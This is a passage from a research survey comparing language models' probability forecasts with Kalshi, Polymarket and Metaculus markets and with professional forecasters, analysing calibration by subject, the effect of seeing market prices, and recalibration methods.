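The five models stayed in the same order, which Yang and colleagues take as a sign that their conclusions are robust. But GPT-5's lead over the market grew from 0.009 to 0.021 as the share of sports events fell. Le found that Kalshi's sports prices were close to calibrated and its political prices were not, so models may have more pricing error to correct outside sports. However, the smallest set has only 152 events, and the uncertainty ranges of GPT-5 and the market overlap.

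Models also make errors in particular subjects for reasons unrelated to how people judge probability. Yang and colleagues tested models' recall of the outcomes of 100 Kalshi events from before October 2023. The models were most reliable on entertainment and often wrong on weather and politics, where the questions tended to concern a figure on a single day, such as the highest temperature in Miami. Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 2.5 Flash reported memories of events in every category, but almost all of those about weather and politics were false. A model that relies on such memories could be overconfident about weather and politics.

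Several leading models beat the market when an event was still far off, but the market was the most accurate forecaster close to resolution. Yang and colleagues attribute the market's late advantage to traders absorbing breaking news faster than models do, and they left forecasts from the last three hours out of the main results. But the models were given the current price and could have matched the market by repeating it. They fell behind because their forecasts departed from that price. If the price is 98% and correct, a forecast of 90% has an expected Brier score 0.0064 higher than a forecast of 98%.

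The models' advantage further ahead of a market's close fits the pattern in Le's data, where sports prices more than a week before the close were too moderate, increasingly so at longer horizons. Thin trading that far ahead could also explain the advantage.

These results come from models released in 2025 or earlier. Lightning Rod, a company that builds forecasting models, later reported that its Foresight V3 reached first place on Prophet Arena, ahead of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The ranking does not show whether those models' errors resemble the market's.

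Some newer models have been tested without market prices, with results broken down by subject. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave four Claude and two Qwen models only the wording of 3,000 Polymarket questions. On questions that resolved after June 2025, the Claude models had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192, compared with 0.216 for always stating the overall share of Yes outcomes. Some of these models had training data from after June 2025, but that seems to have helped little, since Claude Opus 4.1 had the best score despite having the earliest training cutoff of the four.

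The hardest subjects differed even between versions of the same model. On 34 questions about geopolitics, Opus 4.1 had a Brier score of 0.102, its best for any subject, while the newer Opus 4.6 scored 0.229, its worst. Biases that both versions absorbed from similar human writing can't easily explain this difference, but 34 questions is a small sample, and Brier scores don't measure the direction of an error.

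### When seeing the price helps

Yang and colleagues measured the effect of the market price on their sample of 100 events by giving models the price, the news sources, both or neither. Forecasts were best with both and worst with neither. Forecasts made with the price alone were almost as good as those made with both, but adding news made the models' scores more consistent. News helped more in politics than in sports or entertainment.

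Models in the "news only" condition were not shown the market price, but they could still have copied bookmakers' estimates from their sources. For the Real Madrid match, four of the ten sources that GPT-4o found were betting previews.

In *Forecasting Future Language*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested different ways of using the market price. They studied 856 Kalshi contracts on whether a company would say a particular word during its next earnings call, a conference call about its financial results. GPT-5.1 forecast the outcome of each contract using information from at least a week before the call.

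| Forecast | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, no news, transcript or price | 0.264 | 0.199 |
| GPT-5.1 with news | 0.237 | 0.139 |
| GPT-5.1 with the previous call's transcript | 0.204 | 0.111 |
| GPT-5.1 with both | 0.199 | 0.093 |
| GPT-5.1 with both, plus the price | 0.167 | 0.071 |
| The same, with instructions to start from the price and update it | 0.147 | 0.051 |
| Market price alone | 0.140 | 0.065 |
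| 70% market price, 30% updated forecast | 0.139 | 0.067 |

Seeing the market price improved GPT-5.1's forecasts, and instructions to treat it as a starting point improved them further. The model was still less accurate than the market, but it was better calibrated, as many models were on Prophet Arena. The 70/30 mixture had the best Brier score, but it beat the market by only 0.001, on contracts from just 70 calls. Its ECE was higher than that of either forecast in it. Averaging forecasts that rest on partly different information can raise ECE by making the result too moderate.

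Kim and colleagues conclude that the model helps most when the market is uncertain. The updated forecast and the price fell on opposite sides of 50% for 70 contracts. Where the price was between 50% and 70%, the model was right in 22 cases and the market in 16, a difference that chance could easily produce. Outside that range, the market was right in 26 cases and the model in six. The evidence for keeping the market price when it is far from 50% is therefore stronger than the evidence that the model can improve on it when it is close to 50%.

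Seeing the price had a larger effect in tests on ForecastBench. In the original paper, *ForecastBench* (2024), Claude 3.5 Sonnet's Brier score on 76 questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites was 0.133 without the crowd's forecast and 0.107 with it. The scoring exaggerated the benefit because, until a question resolved, the benchmark scored each forecast by its distance from the crowd's latest estimate. A model that copied the crowd therefore did well by definition.

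*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) avoids this problem by using only resolved questions. In 30 runs, ForecastBench had tested the same models on the same questions with and without the market price. Seeing the price improved their scores in 29 of the runs. Converted to Brier scores, the median was about 0.235 without the price, little better than always forecasting 50%, and about 0.102 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored about 0.085, so the models lost accuracy by changing it.

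Dominus also found that forecasters trailed the market by the least where the price was close to 50%. This agrees with Kim and colleagues' result, but arithmetic explains part of the pattern. When a price of 98% is correct, a forecaster who departs from it has almost nothing to gain and a lot to lose.

Some models gave forecasts that barely differed from the market prices they were shown. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger report in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market forecasts in its prompts. The two were identical on 26 of 122 questions, and the median difference was half a percentage point. The prices were typically ten days old, so GPT-4.5 was repeating estimates that might have been out of date.

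A model that can search may find market prices on its own. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* discusses a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system forecast US interest-rate decisions. The system matched the market, and its explanation for one forecast cited heavy reliance on market-based trackers. Before the September 2025 rate cut, traders put the chance of a cut in the low 90s, while the system's forecast dipped below 90% before moving back towards the market. Good Judgment sells human forecasts and chose this example to show their advantage, so it only illustrates how a model can follow the market price and still be more cautious.

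News can move a model's forecast away from the market price, and the effect depends on the subject. *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* (2026) found that the English-language sources models read for the task systematically distorted their forecasts on territorial questions, and that adding Ukrainian military analysis partly offset this. The study measured distortion as distance from the market price, so a justified correction of the market would also count as distortion.

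### Taking over the market's errors

A model that copies prices takes over the market's calibration slope in every subject. A model that follows them cautiously shifts all the slopes but keeps their order. Suppose it adds no information and moves every price towards 50% by multiplying its log-odds by c. If the market's slope is b, then

model's slope = b / c

The table applies this to three of Le's slopes for Kalshi, with c = 0.8 and intercepts of zero. At this value of c, the model always turns a price of 70% into a forecast of 66%.

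| Kalshi prices | Market's slope | Model's slope | True chance at a price of 70% | Model's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics, two days to a week before the close | 1.83 | 2.29 | 83% | 66% |
| Sports, two days to a week before the close | 1.04 | 1.30 | 71% | 66% |
| Weather, last hour | 0.69 | 0.86 | 64% | 66% |

The model shows the same caution in every subject, and the differences between subjects come entirely from the market prices. This caution makes the model worse than the market in politics and better in last-hour weather. Someone who looked at only one subject could therefore wrongly conclude that the model had corrected a human bias, based on weather, or that it had an even stronger one, based on politics.

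Hiding the price can distinguish copying from inheritance if the model's sources also contain no betting odds. But Prophet Arena's experiment with and without prices is too small to estimate slopes by subject. It used 100 events drawn at random from a collection in which 7% were political, so it probably included about seven political events.

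## KalshiBench and related tests: overconfidence by subject

Prophet Arena's models saw a market price before they answered. For KalshiBench, a benchmark published in December 2025, Nel gave five models neither a price nor any news, so they had only their training to rely on. The models were overconfident, the reverse of the favourite–longshot bias. However, the published results make the forecasts look much worse than they were, because of a misunderstanding about what the models' numbers meant.

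### What "confidence" meant

Nel drew 300 Kalshi questions at random from those that closed after 1 October 2025, the latest training cutoff among the models. The questions covered 13 subjects, and 40% resolved Yes. Each model received the question and its settlement rules, reasoned about them, answered Yes or No, and rated its confidence that the answer was Yes from 0 to 100. Nel also instructed the models in the prompt to be calibrated.

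A model that expects No should therefore give a number below 50. GPT-5.2 answered No 231 times but gave only one number below 50. It was almost certainly stating confidence in its own answer, so a No with a 95 meant a 5% chance of Yes. Nel calculated expected calibration error (ECE) and Brier scores as if the same 95 meant a 95% chance of Yes.

The effect is large. GPT-5.2 gave a number of 90 or more on 104 questions. Nel reports an accuracy of 33.7% for these, but that figure is the share that resolved Yes. Elsewhere, Nel reports that the model's answers at this level of confidence were wrong 27.7% of the time, so about 72% were right.

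The table's fifth column gives the minimum count of No answers that came with a number of 50 or more. The last column is an approximate recalculation from Nel's published averages that treats every number as the model's confidence in its own answer.

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Published ECE | No answers with 50 or more | Published Brier score | Recalculated Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
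| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 73.8% | 0.120 | 14 of 191 | 0.227 | 0.22 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 73.7% | 0.284 | 161 of 204 | 0.339 | 0.22 |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 79.4% | 0.298 | 141 of 211 | 0.347 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 81.7% | 0.297 | 108 of 228 | 0.346 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.2, extended reasoning | 65.3% | 80.1% | 0.395 | 230 of 231 | 0.433 | 0.25 |

Nel concludes that only Claude beat the base-rate score of 0.24. On the recalculated scores, DeepSeek also beat it, Kimi roughly matched it, and the other two did slightly worse.

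Nel also concludes that extended reasoning harms calibration, because GPT-5.2 used the most tokens (about 2.1 million, against 224,000 to 624,000 for the others) and had the worst ECE. The gap between confidence and accuracy is a safer measure, because it doesn't depend on which scale the model used. GPT-5.2's gap was 15 points, slightly smaller than Qwen's 16. The two models that used the fewest tokens, Claude and DeepSeek, still had the smallest gaps, at 4.5 and 9 points. But each of the five models comes from a different company, so any part of their training could explain the difference. Claude's gap is also small enough to be due to chance.

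### The reverse of the favourite–longshot bias

A forecaster who is always 80% sure and right 65% of the time has a calibration slope of about 0.45, while the slopes Le found for political prices on Kalshi were mostly well above 1.

The contrast is clearest at the lowest probabilities. The misunderstanding has little effect there, because a model stating confidence in its own answer would rarely go below 50%. Claude gave 36 questions an average probability of 5%, and 19% of them resolved Yes. Kimi gave 38 questions an average of 5%, and 26% resolved Yes. Qwen gave 73 questions an average of 4%, and 36% resolved Yes. Kalshi traders make the opposite mistake, paying too much for contracts priced this low. Nel didn't score the market prices of the 300 questions, so this comparison is between different sets of questions.

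Nel suggests that human feedback during training rewards answers that sound confident. Alur and colleagues suspect that the same kind of training makes models hedge towards 50%. Neither paper tested its explanation, and if this training could cause either overconfidence or hedging, it can't be used to predict which one a model will show.

Random noise can also make forecasts look too extreme, but variation between runs is probably too small to explain most of this overconfidence. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, averaging ten runs of GPT-5.1 lowered its Brier score by 6.6%, which implies single runs typically varied by about 10 percentage points. The computer scientist Kevin Murphy (2026) measured similar variation in two Gemini models in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*. Near 50%, 10 points is about 0.4 on the log-odds scale. Claude's KalshiBench forecasts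 had a standard deviation of about 1.5 on that scale, so this much noise would lower a calibration slope of 1 only to about 0.93. Errors that recur on every run, such as overreacting to a question's wording, could lower it further.

Missing information is a more likely cause if the models didn't allow for it. Suppose a model's information from the spring justified a forecast of 90%. By autumn, a third of such cases have fallen to even odds and the rest are still at 90%. The true average is then about 77%, and a model that still forecasts 90% has a slope of about 0.54.

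This fits the good calibration Yang and colleagues found on Prophet Arena, where the models had news and prices. But it doesn't explain the differences between models on KalshiBench. Claude was the least overconfident, even though its training data ended in April 2025, earlier than any other model's.

### KalshiBench by subject

Nel reports results by subject only for Claude, and gives accuracy and Brier scores but not average confidence, so the results can't show whether Claude was more overconfident in some subjects than others. Brier scores also depend on each subject's share of Yes outcomes, so the table gives Claude's skill relative to a forecaster who always uses that share as the probability of Yes.

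| Subject | Questions | Resolved Yes | Claude's Brier score | Base-rate score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 47 | 36% | 0.187 | 0.231 | +0.19 |
| Sports | 83 | 35% | 0.193 | 0.227 | +0.15 |
| Elections | 24 | 21% | 0.172 | 0.165 | −0.04 |
| Politics and companies | 85 | 55% | 0.265 | 0.247 | −0.07 |
| Crypto | 11 | 27% | 0.240 | 0.198 | −0.21 |
| Mentions (whether someone says a given word) | 19 | 37% | 0.357 | 0.233 | −0.53 |

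Elections had the best Brier score of the six, and Nel lists them among the subjects in which models do well. But only five of the 24 election questions resolved Yes, and a forecaster who gave every question that same 5-in-24 chance would have scored slightly better.

Nel's results by subject leave out politics and companies, which make up 28% of the sample. The table's combined score for these two subjects is what remains after subtracting the other subjects from Claude's overall score, and it is worse than the score for always saying 50%. Le found by far the largest human bias in politics, so the results lack the comparison that matters most for judging whether models inherit human biases.

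The differences between subjects could easily be due to chance. Claude's squared error had a standard deviation of about 0.24 per question, which gives a standard error of about 0.06 for the 19 "mentions" questions. Claude's score on them was a little over two standard errors from the overall average, which is not unusual for the most extreme of a dozen subjects. A rough test of all the subjects together gives a p-value of about 0.1.

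Comparing calibration slopes is the better test for inheritance, but it would take far more questions than KalshiBench has. The largest subject in KalshiBench has 83 questions. Le's noise-adjusted slopes for politics and weather differ by about 0.18, and detecting a difference of that size would take at least 1,200 questions in each subject if models' forecasts are as spread out as Claude's.

### When news helps and when it hurts

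Giving models news should help show whether missing information causes these errors. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, tested four models with and without news. They started with about 10,000 questions from Polymarket, Metaculus and Manifold, removed obscure and personal ones, and sampled 25 in each of six subjects. In the tests with news, each model received up to ten news extracts from before the question was created.

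Some of their Brier scores seem to have the same problem as KalshiBench's. Without news, GPT-4.1 was right on 88% of geopolitics questions but had a Brier score of 0.40. If its probabilities had always favored the answers it gave, each correct answer would have added at most 0.25 and each wrong one at most 1, so the average could not have exceeded 0.34. The table therefore uses accuracy, averaged over the four models, and gives Brier scores only for GPT-5, whose scores show no such contradiction.

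The last column comes from a larger experiment, *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026). *TimeSeek* tested ten models on 150 Kalshi markets at five points in each market's life, with and without web search, and without giving them the market price. The column shows how much search changed the models' Brier skill on average, measured here against the market price instead of the base rate.

| Subject | Accuracy without news | Accuracy with news | GPT-5's Brier score without news | GPT-5's Brier score with news | Change in skill with search |
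|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 47% | 59% | 0.26 | 0.23 | +0.96 (macroeconomics), +0.07 (financial markets) |
| Sports | 52% | 59% | 0.28 | 0.23 | +0.39 |
| Politics | 67% | 68% | 0.21 | 0.18 | −0.08 |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% | 0.14 | 0.13 | not tested |
| Technology | 68% | 58% | 0.24 | 0.23 | −0.03 (with science) |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% | 0.24 | 0.27 | not tested |

The two experiments had broadly similar results, despite using different models and questions. News or search helped in economics and sport, but helped little in politics. In technology, it reduced accuracy in the first experiment and made little difference in the second.

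The effect was largest in macroeconomics, where search improved all ten models. Search lowered Claude Opus 4.5's Brier score from 2.4 times the market's to 0.84 times. Many of these questions depend on a statistic whose last published value is easy to look up. In politics, search made seven of the ten models worse. GPT-5.2 nearly matched the market without search, but with search its Brier score was almost 50% higher than the market's.

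These figures have no margins of error. Lee and colleagues used 30 markets per subject and repeated each at five dates, which adds forecasts but no new outcomes. In Karkar and Chopra's experiment, one changed answer moves a model's accuracy in a subject by four points. The accuracy losses from news were mostly in the older models, and GPT-5 had none in any subject.

One of Karkar and Chopra's questions, created on 11 June 2025, was whether the S&P 500 share index would be above 6,050 on 13 June. Without news, the model had no current figure for the index, so it estimated the chance from several possible levels. These estimates were about 10% if the index was at 5,800 and 50–65% if it was already at 6,000 or more, and the model's overall forecast was 34%. With news that the index had recently returned to about 6,000 and that strategists had raised their targets, its forecast was 54%. The question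 resolved No.

Karkar and Chopra call this recency bias, meaning that the model gave too much weight to the latest headlines. But the news was accurate and relevant, and it improved the model's picture of the market. The model's main error seems to have been misjudging a simple probability afterwards. It reasoned that the index needed to rise about 0.8% in two trading days and put the chance of that at 45–55%. If daily moves have a standard deviation of about 1%, the chance is only about 28%.

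Rumours caused a different problem. One question asked whether US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June 2025. After the model read reports of tariffs as high as 145%, its probability rose from 12% to 42%, and the question resolved No. Karkar and Chopra describe this as a switch from No to Yes, but in the full answers they print, the model answered No both times.

News can also change how a model interprets a question. A model was asked whether applications for "MATS" would open in March. Without news, it correctly interpreted MATS as an academic programme and gave 58%. With news, it interpreted MATS as the Mid-America Trucking Show and gave 35%. The question resolved Yes.

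A model could make any of these mistakes without a human-like bias about small probabilities. But people may make the rumour error too, since following the same speculative coverage could lead them to overestimate the chance of a dramatic event.

### Older models against expert forecasters

Lu tested 12 models, including GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all now at least a year and a half old. For each question, every model received up to 30 news summaries and made five forecasts. Most were overconfident about events they considered likely. Qwen3-32B rated events as nearly certain when they happened only about half the time, and GPT-4.1 was well calibrated only for forecasts up to about 70%. Forecasts below 10% were reasonably accurate, unlike the lowest forecasts on KalshiBench, perhaps because Lu's models were given news.

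Changing the prompt could reverse the error. When Lu asked for a film script in which two famous forecasters discuss the event after it was due to happen, the two Claude models became strongly underconfident. Events to which they gave a 50% chance happened about 80% of the time.

Lu also compared the models with ten forecasters whom Metaculus had hired for their strong records, and the results show no clear difference between these experts and o3. The experts' average Brier score was 0.157 on 157 questions, slightly worse than o3's 0.1352 on 334. On a second set of questions, the experts averaged 0.122 and o3 0.138. Both gaps are within the margin of error, and the experts answered only some of the questions the models did. Lu concluded that the experts were far ahead, but this compared the experts' score on their median question, 0.0225, with o3's average over all questions.

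o3 and the experts both did best on health questions, followed by politics and then economics. Lu reports only median scores for the experts in each subject, so the sizes of their errors cannot be compared with the models'.

Results were unstable for subjects with few questions. GPT-4.1's Brier score on sports questions was 0.146 in the main set, which had 32 of them, and 0.329 in the second set, which had six.

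### Do the rankings agree?

The September 2026 study by Li and colleagues has enough questions to test some differences between subjects. On Polymarket questions that resolved after June 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 had a Brier score of 0.123 on 115 weather questions and 0.205 on 243 sports questions. That gap is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance if the questions are independent. Two of the other three Claude models had a similar gap.

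However, unequal base rates could explain most of the gap. Li and colleagues don't give the share of Yes outcomes in each subject, but on Kalshi it is 24% for weather and 41% for sports. A forecaster who always gave those shares as probabilities would score 0.182 on weather and 0.242 on sports, a gap of 0.060, compared with 0.082 for Claude Opus 4.1. Polymarket's daily temperature contracts each cover a narrow range, so their share of Yes outcomes may be even lower, in which case base rates could explain more of the gap.

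The table compares the subjects that appear in several studies. The first four columns of figures are Brier scores, where lower is better, and the last is skill against the market price, where higher is better.

| Subject | Nel: Claude Opus 4.5, no news | Karkar and Chopra: GPT-5, no news | Lu: o3, news | Li and colleagues: Claude Opus 4.1, no news | Lee and colleagues: Claude Opus 4.5, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
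| Politics | 0.265 (with companies) | 0.21 | 0.120 | 0.179 | −0.38 |
| Sports | 0.193 | 0.28 | 0.165 | 0.205 | +0.29 |
| Economics and finance | 0.244 (12 questions) | 0.26 | 0.135 | 0.101 (14 questions) | +0.16 (macroeconomics), −0.61 (financial markets) |
| Science and technology | 0.608 (1 question) | 0.24 | 0.149 | 0.159 | −0.15 |
| Entertainment | 0.187 | 0.24 | 0.174 | 0.150 (14 questions) | not tested |

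Models did better on politics than on sports in three of the studies and worse in the other two. Sports forecasts had weak raw Brier scores, but sports was Claude's best subject when Lee and colleagues compared its forecasts with the market's. Both can be true because many matches are close to even, which raises every forecaster's Brier score, including the market's. In politics, Claude's errors were 38% larger than the market's, even with search.

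Results for a subject also depend on which questions are chosen. In Murphy's tests on ForecastBench, differences in question difficulty accounted for 62% of the variation in performance. "Politics" questions can be about approval ratings in one study and whether a bill passes in another, so even a real difference between subjects may not hold for a new set of questions.

### Newer models with web access

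More recent models with web search are not consistently overconfident. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok search the web and forecast each of the 104 matches about a day before kick-off. All four were underconfident, in that the outcomes they rated most likely happened more often than they predicted. Their ECEs for these outcomes ranged from 0.068 to 0.116.

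This error is in the direction of the favourite–longshot bias, and the betting odds had it too. Favourites that the odds put at about 62% won 78% of the time. Each model's probabilities for the first-listed team correlated at 0.97 to 0.99 with those implied by the odds. Claude cited the odds in every forecast. Gemini cited them in only 12%, but its probabilities were still close to them.

The models may have copied the odds or reached similar conclusions from the same team news. Either way, the underconfidence may be due to chance. The share of correct picks across 104 matches has a standard error of nearly 5 points, and Ding and colleagues note that favourites did unusually well in this tournament.

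Tests on broader sets of questions had mixed results. Moving GPT-5.1's forecasts away from 50% made them slightly worse, so they were not too moderate overall. Murphy found no clear overall benefit from recalibrating Gemini 3.1 Pro's forecasts, which were overconfident on Polymarket questions but underconfident on questions from DBnomics, a database of economic statistics.

| Study | Models | Question source | Information given | Direction of error | Domains tested |
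|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nel | 5, from 2025 | Kalshi | Question and rules only | Too extreme | 13 |
| Karkar and Chopra | 4, from 2025 | Polymarket, Metaculus, Manifold | With and without news | Not reported | 6 |
| Lu | 12, from 2024–25 | Metaculus | News summaries | Too extreme on likely events; Claude too moderate with a story prompt | 7 |
| Li and colleagues | 6, from 2024–25 | Polymarket | Question only | Not reported | 9 |
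| Lee and colleagues | 10, from 2025–26 | Kalshi | With and without search, no price | Not reported | 5 |
| *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* | GPT-5.1 | ForecastBench | Search | Not too moderate | Not separated |
| Murphy | Mainly Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 | ForecastBench | Search, data tools and usually the crowd's forecast | Too extreme on Polymarket, too moderate on DBnomics | By source, not subject |
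| Ding and colleagues | 4, from 2026 | World Cup matches | Web search, including odds | Too moderate on favourites | Football |

Whether models are overconfident or underconfident varies more clearly with the information and prompt they are given than with the subject. Models without news gave forecasts that were too extreme, while the four that could look up betting odds showed the same error as the odds. All these models were pretrained on human writing, so that alone can't explain why some were overconfident and others underconfident.

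## Live Metaculus tournaments: recalibrating models against professional forecasters

In a live tournament, the events have not happened yet, so models cannot have learned the outcomes in training. Tournaments also give developers a reason to correct their models' forecasts, and if a correction improves accuracy, its direction shows which way the forecasts were biased. By 2026, the best bots on Metaculus were almost as accurate as professional forecasters. The evidence on how to correct the bots' forecasts is less clear, and a single correction for all subjects can miss large errors in each.

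### How FutureEval works

FutureEval is Metaculus's series of tournaments for bots, programs that use language models to submit forecasts automatically. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) analysed the spring 2026 tournament, in which 173 bots forecast on 297 scored questions in 17 categories. Each question was open to bots for 90 minutes. Ten Pros, professional forecasters whom Metaculus selects for their records on the site, also answered 99 of these questions. The Pros had three days to answer, and the bots answered in the last 90 minutes of that period.

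The bots and the Pros could not see each other's forecasts, so the bots could not copy the Pros, though a bot could still have found a market price for a similar event elsewhere. The Pros could see and discuss one another's forecasts.

Metaculus formed a team of ten bots based on their scores on the questions that the Pros did not answer. Otherwise, the team might have included bots that were merely lucky on the comparison questions. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts. If the event happened, the bot team's head-to-head score was

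100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability)

If the event did not happen, the same formula used the probabilities the two teams gave to No. Suppose the bots said 70% and the Pros said 80%. The bots would lose about 13 points if the event happened and gain about 41 if it did not. A score of zero means the teams did equally well.

### From a clear loss to a near tie

| Tournament | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
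|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −6.6 to 6.1 |

The summer figure and its p-value of 0.935 come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). The interval in the table is an estimate from that p-value. In Q2 2025, the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did. By spring 2026, the difference was about 1%. That improvement is much too large to be chance, although the questions and bots had also changed. The change from spring to summer could easily be chance (p = 0.784).

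Individual Pros kept an advantage for longer. In spring, nine of the ten scored higher than every individual bot, but in summer only four did.

The spring result, a near tie overall, also varied by question type. The bots scored −2.51 on yes-or-no questions, −5.02 on multiple-choice questions and +3.47 on numeric ones. The samples were small, but the Pros may have had a slight advantage on yes-or-no questions, the type that most research on probability bias uses.

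Results on ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, also showed near parity. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and the other half are generated from data such as share prices and economic statistics. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported no statistically significant difference between several AI systems and superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The p-value was 0.41 for the leading system, from Cassi AI, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind.

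These p-values do not prove that the systems are equally good. The superforecasters last made forecasts in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for differences between the questions. Dominus found that the human score for market questions was based on only 57 resolved questions, and that the superforecasters had seen market prices, which the AI systems could also see. Good Judgment objects that some "market" questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, can be answered from a database.

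### How equal scores can hide a bias

Two teams can tie because they share a bias. If both forecast 70% for events that happen 80% of the time, their head-to-head score is zero on every question, even though both are too moderate.

Opposite biases can also produce a tie. Suppose these events each have a true chance of 80%, and the bots forecast 70% while the Pros forecast 88%. The bots are then too moderate and the Pros too extreme. The bots lose 22.9 points when an event happens and gain 91.6 when it doesn't, so their average score is almost exactly zero.

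The spring results show a milder form of this pattern. The Pros scored higher on 64% of the questions, but the bots won many of theirs by larger margins. This would happen if the Pros' forecasts were typically further from 50%, but the scores alone can't show which team was better calibrated.

The results for individual categories are too imprecise to settle this. In spring, the score on a single question typically varied by about 18 points, and there were only about six of the 99 shared questions per category, on average. An average over six questions has a 95% interval of about ±19 points, nearly as large as the bots' deficit in Q2 2025. The bots could therefore have been far behind in one category and far ahead in another without anyone being able to tell.

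Average scores on ForecastBench could also hide that a forecaster is too moderate between 30% and 70%, because relatively few questions fall in that range. Dominus found that half of the benchmark's market questions had prices within 5 percentage points of 0% or 100%.

### Pushing averaged forecasts outwards

Averages of people's forecasts tend to be too close to 50% because each person holds only part of the group's information. Researchers such as Satopää and colleagues therefore extremize the average, which means moving it further from 50%. Alur and colleagues use a formula from Baron and colleagues (2014) that averages the forecasts' log-odds and multiplies the result by a number d. This is the same as recalibrating the averaged forecast with a slope of d and no intercept.

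Extremizing is not always justified. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) shows that it is likely to help when the best-informed forecaster knows much less than the group as a whole. It also requires a reference point to push forecasts away from, usually 50%. Peker and Wilkening (2022) warn in *Robust recalibration of aggregate probability forecasts using meta-beliefs* that using 50% can make calibration worse when the forecasters share a biased starting point.

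The starting point can change the direction of the correction. Suppose a group's average forecast is 40% for a type of event that happens 30% of the time. With d = 1.73, pushing the forecast away from 50% lowers it to 33%, but pushing it away from the 30% base rate raises it to 48%, because the group had evidence that the event was more likely than usual. About a third of the yes-or-no questions in FutureEval's spring tournament resolved Yes, so 50% is not an obvious starting point there.

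Ten runs of one model are less independent than ten people because they share the same training, though they may find different articles. Averaging the runs reduces random variation but may add little information, in which case there is less reason to push the average towards 0% or 100%. The same applies to averaging the Pros' forecasts, since they can read each other's reasoning. Adding more bots didn't help either. In summer 2026, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, far below the top ten bots' −0.26.

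Software failures can also make average forecasts too moderate. Murphy describes a system that records 50% when a run fails. If four runs return 95% and one fails, the average is 86%. Averaging the log-odds instead gives about 91%. Either result would look like human-style hedging, but the 50% recorded for the failed run would be the cause.

### Which way to correct the bots

The best evidence that AI forecasts need to be moved further from 50% comes from Alur and colleagues. On 498 ForecastBench questions, the slope that gave their system the best Brier score was 2.27, which turns a forecast of 70% into 87%. For the median superforecaster forecast, the best slope was 1.72, which turns 70% into 81%. Both slopes are above 1, so both sets of forecasts were too close to 50%, and the AI system's were more so.

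We would expect this if models inherited human biases, but there are other explanations. The system combined ten runs, and the human forecast was the median of about eight people per question, so combining forecasts could have made both too moderate. The types of question on ForecastBench could also matter. In Murphy's data, almost none of the questions about new vaccines resolved Yes, while 99% of those about whether a swimming record would stand did. Forecasts of 5% or 95% on such questions look too moderate. On share prices, none of the methods Murphy compared did better than chance, so a confident forecast would probably be too extreme. A single slope for the whole benchmark therefore depends on its mix of questions.

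A correction fitted to one set of questions also helps less on another. Alur and colleagues' uncorrected forecasts had a Brier score of 0.1140. A slope fitted to the same benchmark, but tested on questions left out of the fit, improved this to 0.1071. A slope fitted to an older set of questions improved it only to 0.1104, about half as much. The researchers chose a fixed slope of √3 (about 1.73) to avoid tailoring the system to one benchmark.

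When the same lab tried this correction on GPT-5.1 in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, the forecasts became less consistent and slightly less accurate. For sets of outcomes where exactly one must happen, the lab measured how far the probabilities were from adding up to 100%. Pushing the forecasts away from 50% increased this error by 28%. For example, if three candidates have chances of 60%, 30% and 10%, a slope of √3 changes these to 67%, 19% and 2%, which add up to 88%.

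In a synthesis of eleven of its own analyses, Metaculus (2026) found a larger benefit from recalibrating bots. Recalibrating their forecasts from the first two quarters of 2025 improved the Brier score by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions (p = 0.00052) and by 0.005 on multiple-choice questions. The synthesis does not give the fitted slope or intercept, so it is unclear whether the bots had been too moderate, too extreme or biased towards Yes.

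If recalibrated forecasts match the observed frequencies exactly, the improvement in the Brier score equals the average squared change in the forecasts, so an improvement of 0.016 corresponds to changes of typically about 13 percentage points. A lean of 13 points towards Yes could produce this, as could a slope of roughly 2 or roughly 0.5. The result therefore shows that the bots had substantial errors, but not that they shared the usual human bias.

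Recalibrating only one side of a comparison can also change which side scores better. Metaculus's synthesis describes a system with a Brier score of 0.0999 on 177 questions, slightly worse than the human crowd's 0.0952. Recalibration improved the system's score to 0.0934, better than the crowd's, but the researchers did not recalibrate the crowd. Alur and colleagues recalibrated both sides, and their system still scored slightly better than the superforecasters.

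Bot makers disagree about whether to push forecasts toward the extremes. After the spring 2026 tournament, 37 of them gave advice to other developers. Metaculus reported that they disagreed about post-processing and that avoiding overconfidence was a common theme. It cautioned that many bot makers can't run controlled tests, so some of their advice may be mistaken.

### Limits on extreme forecasts

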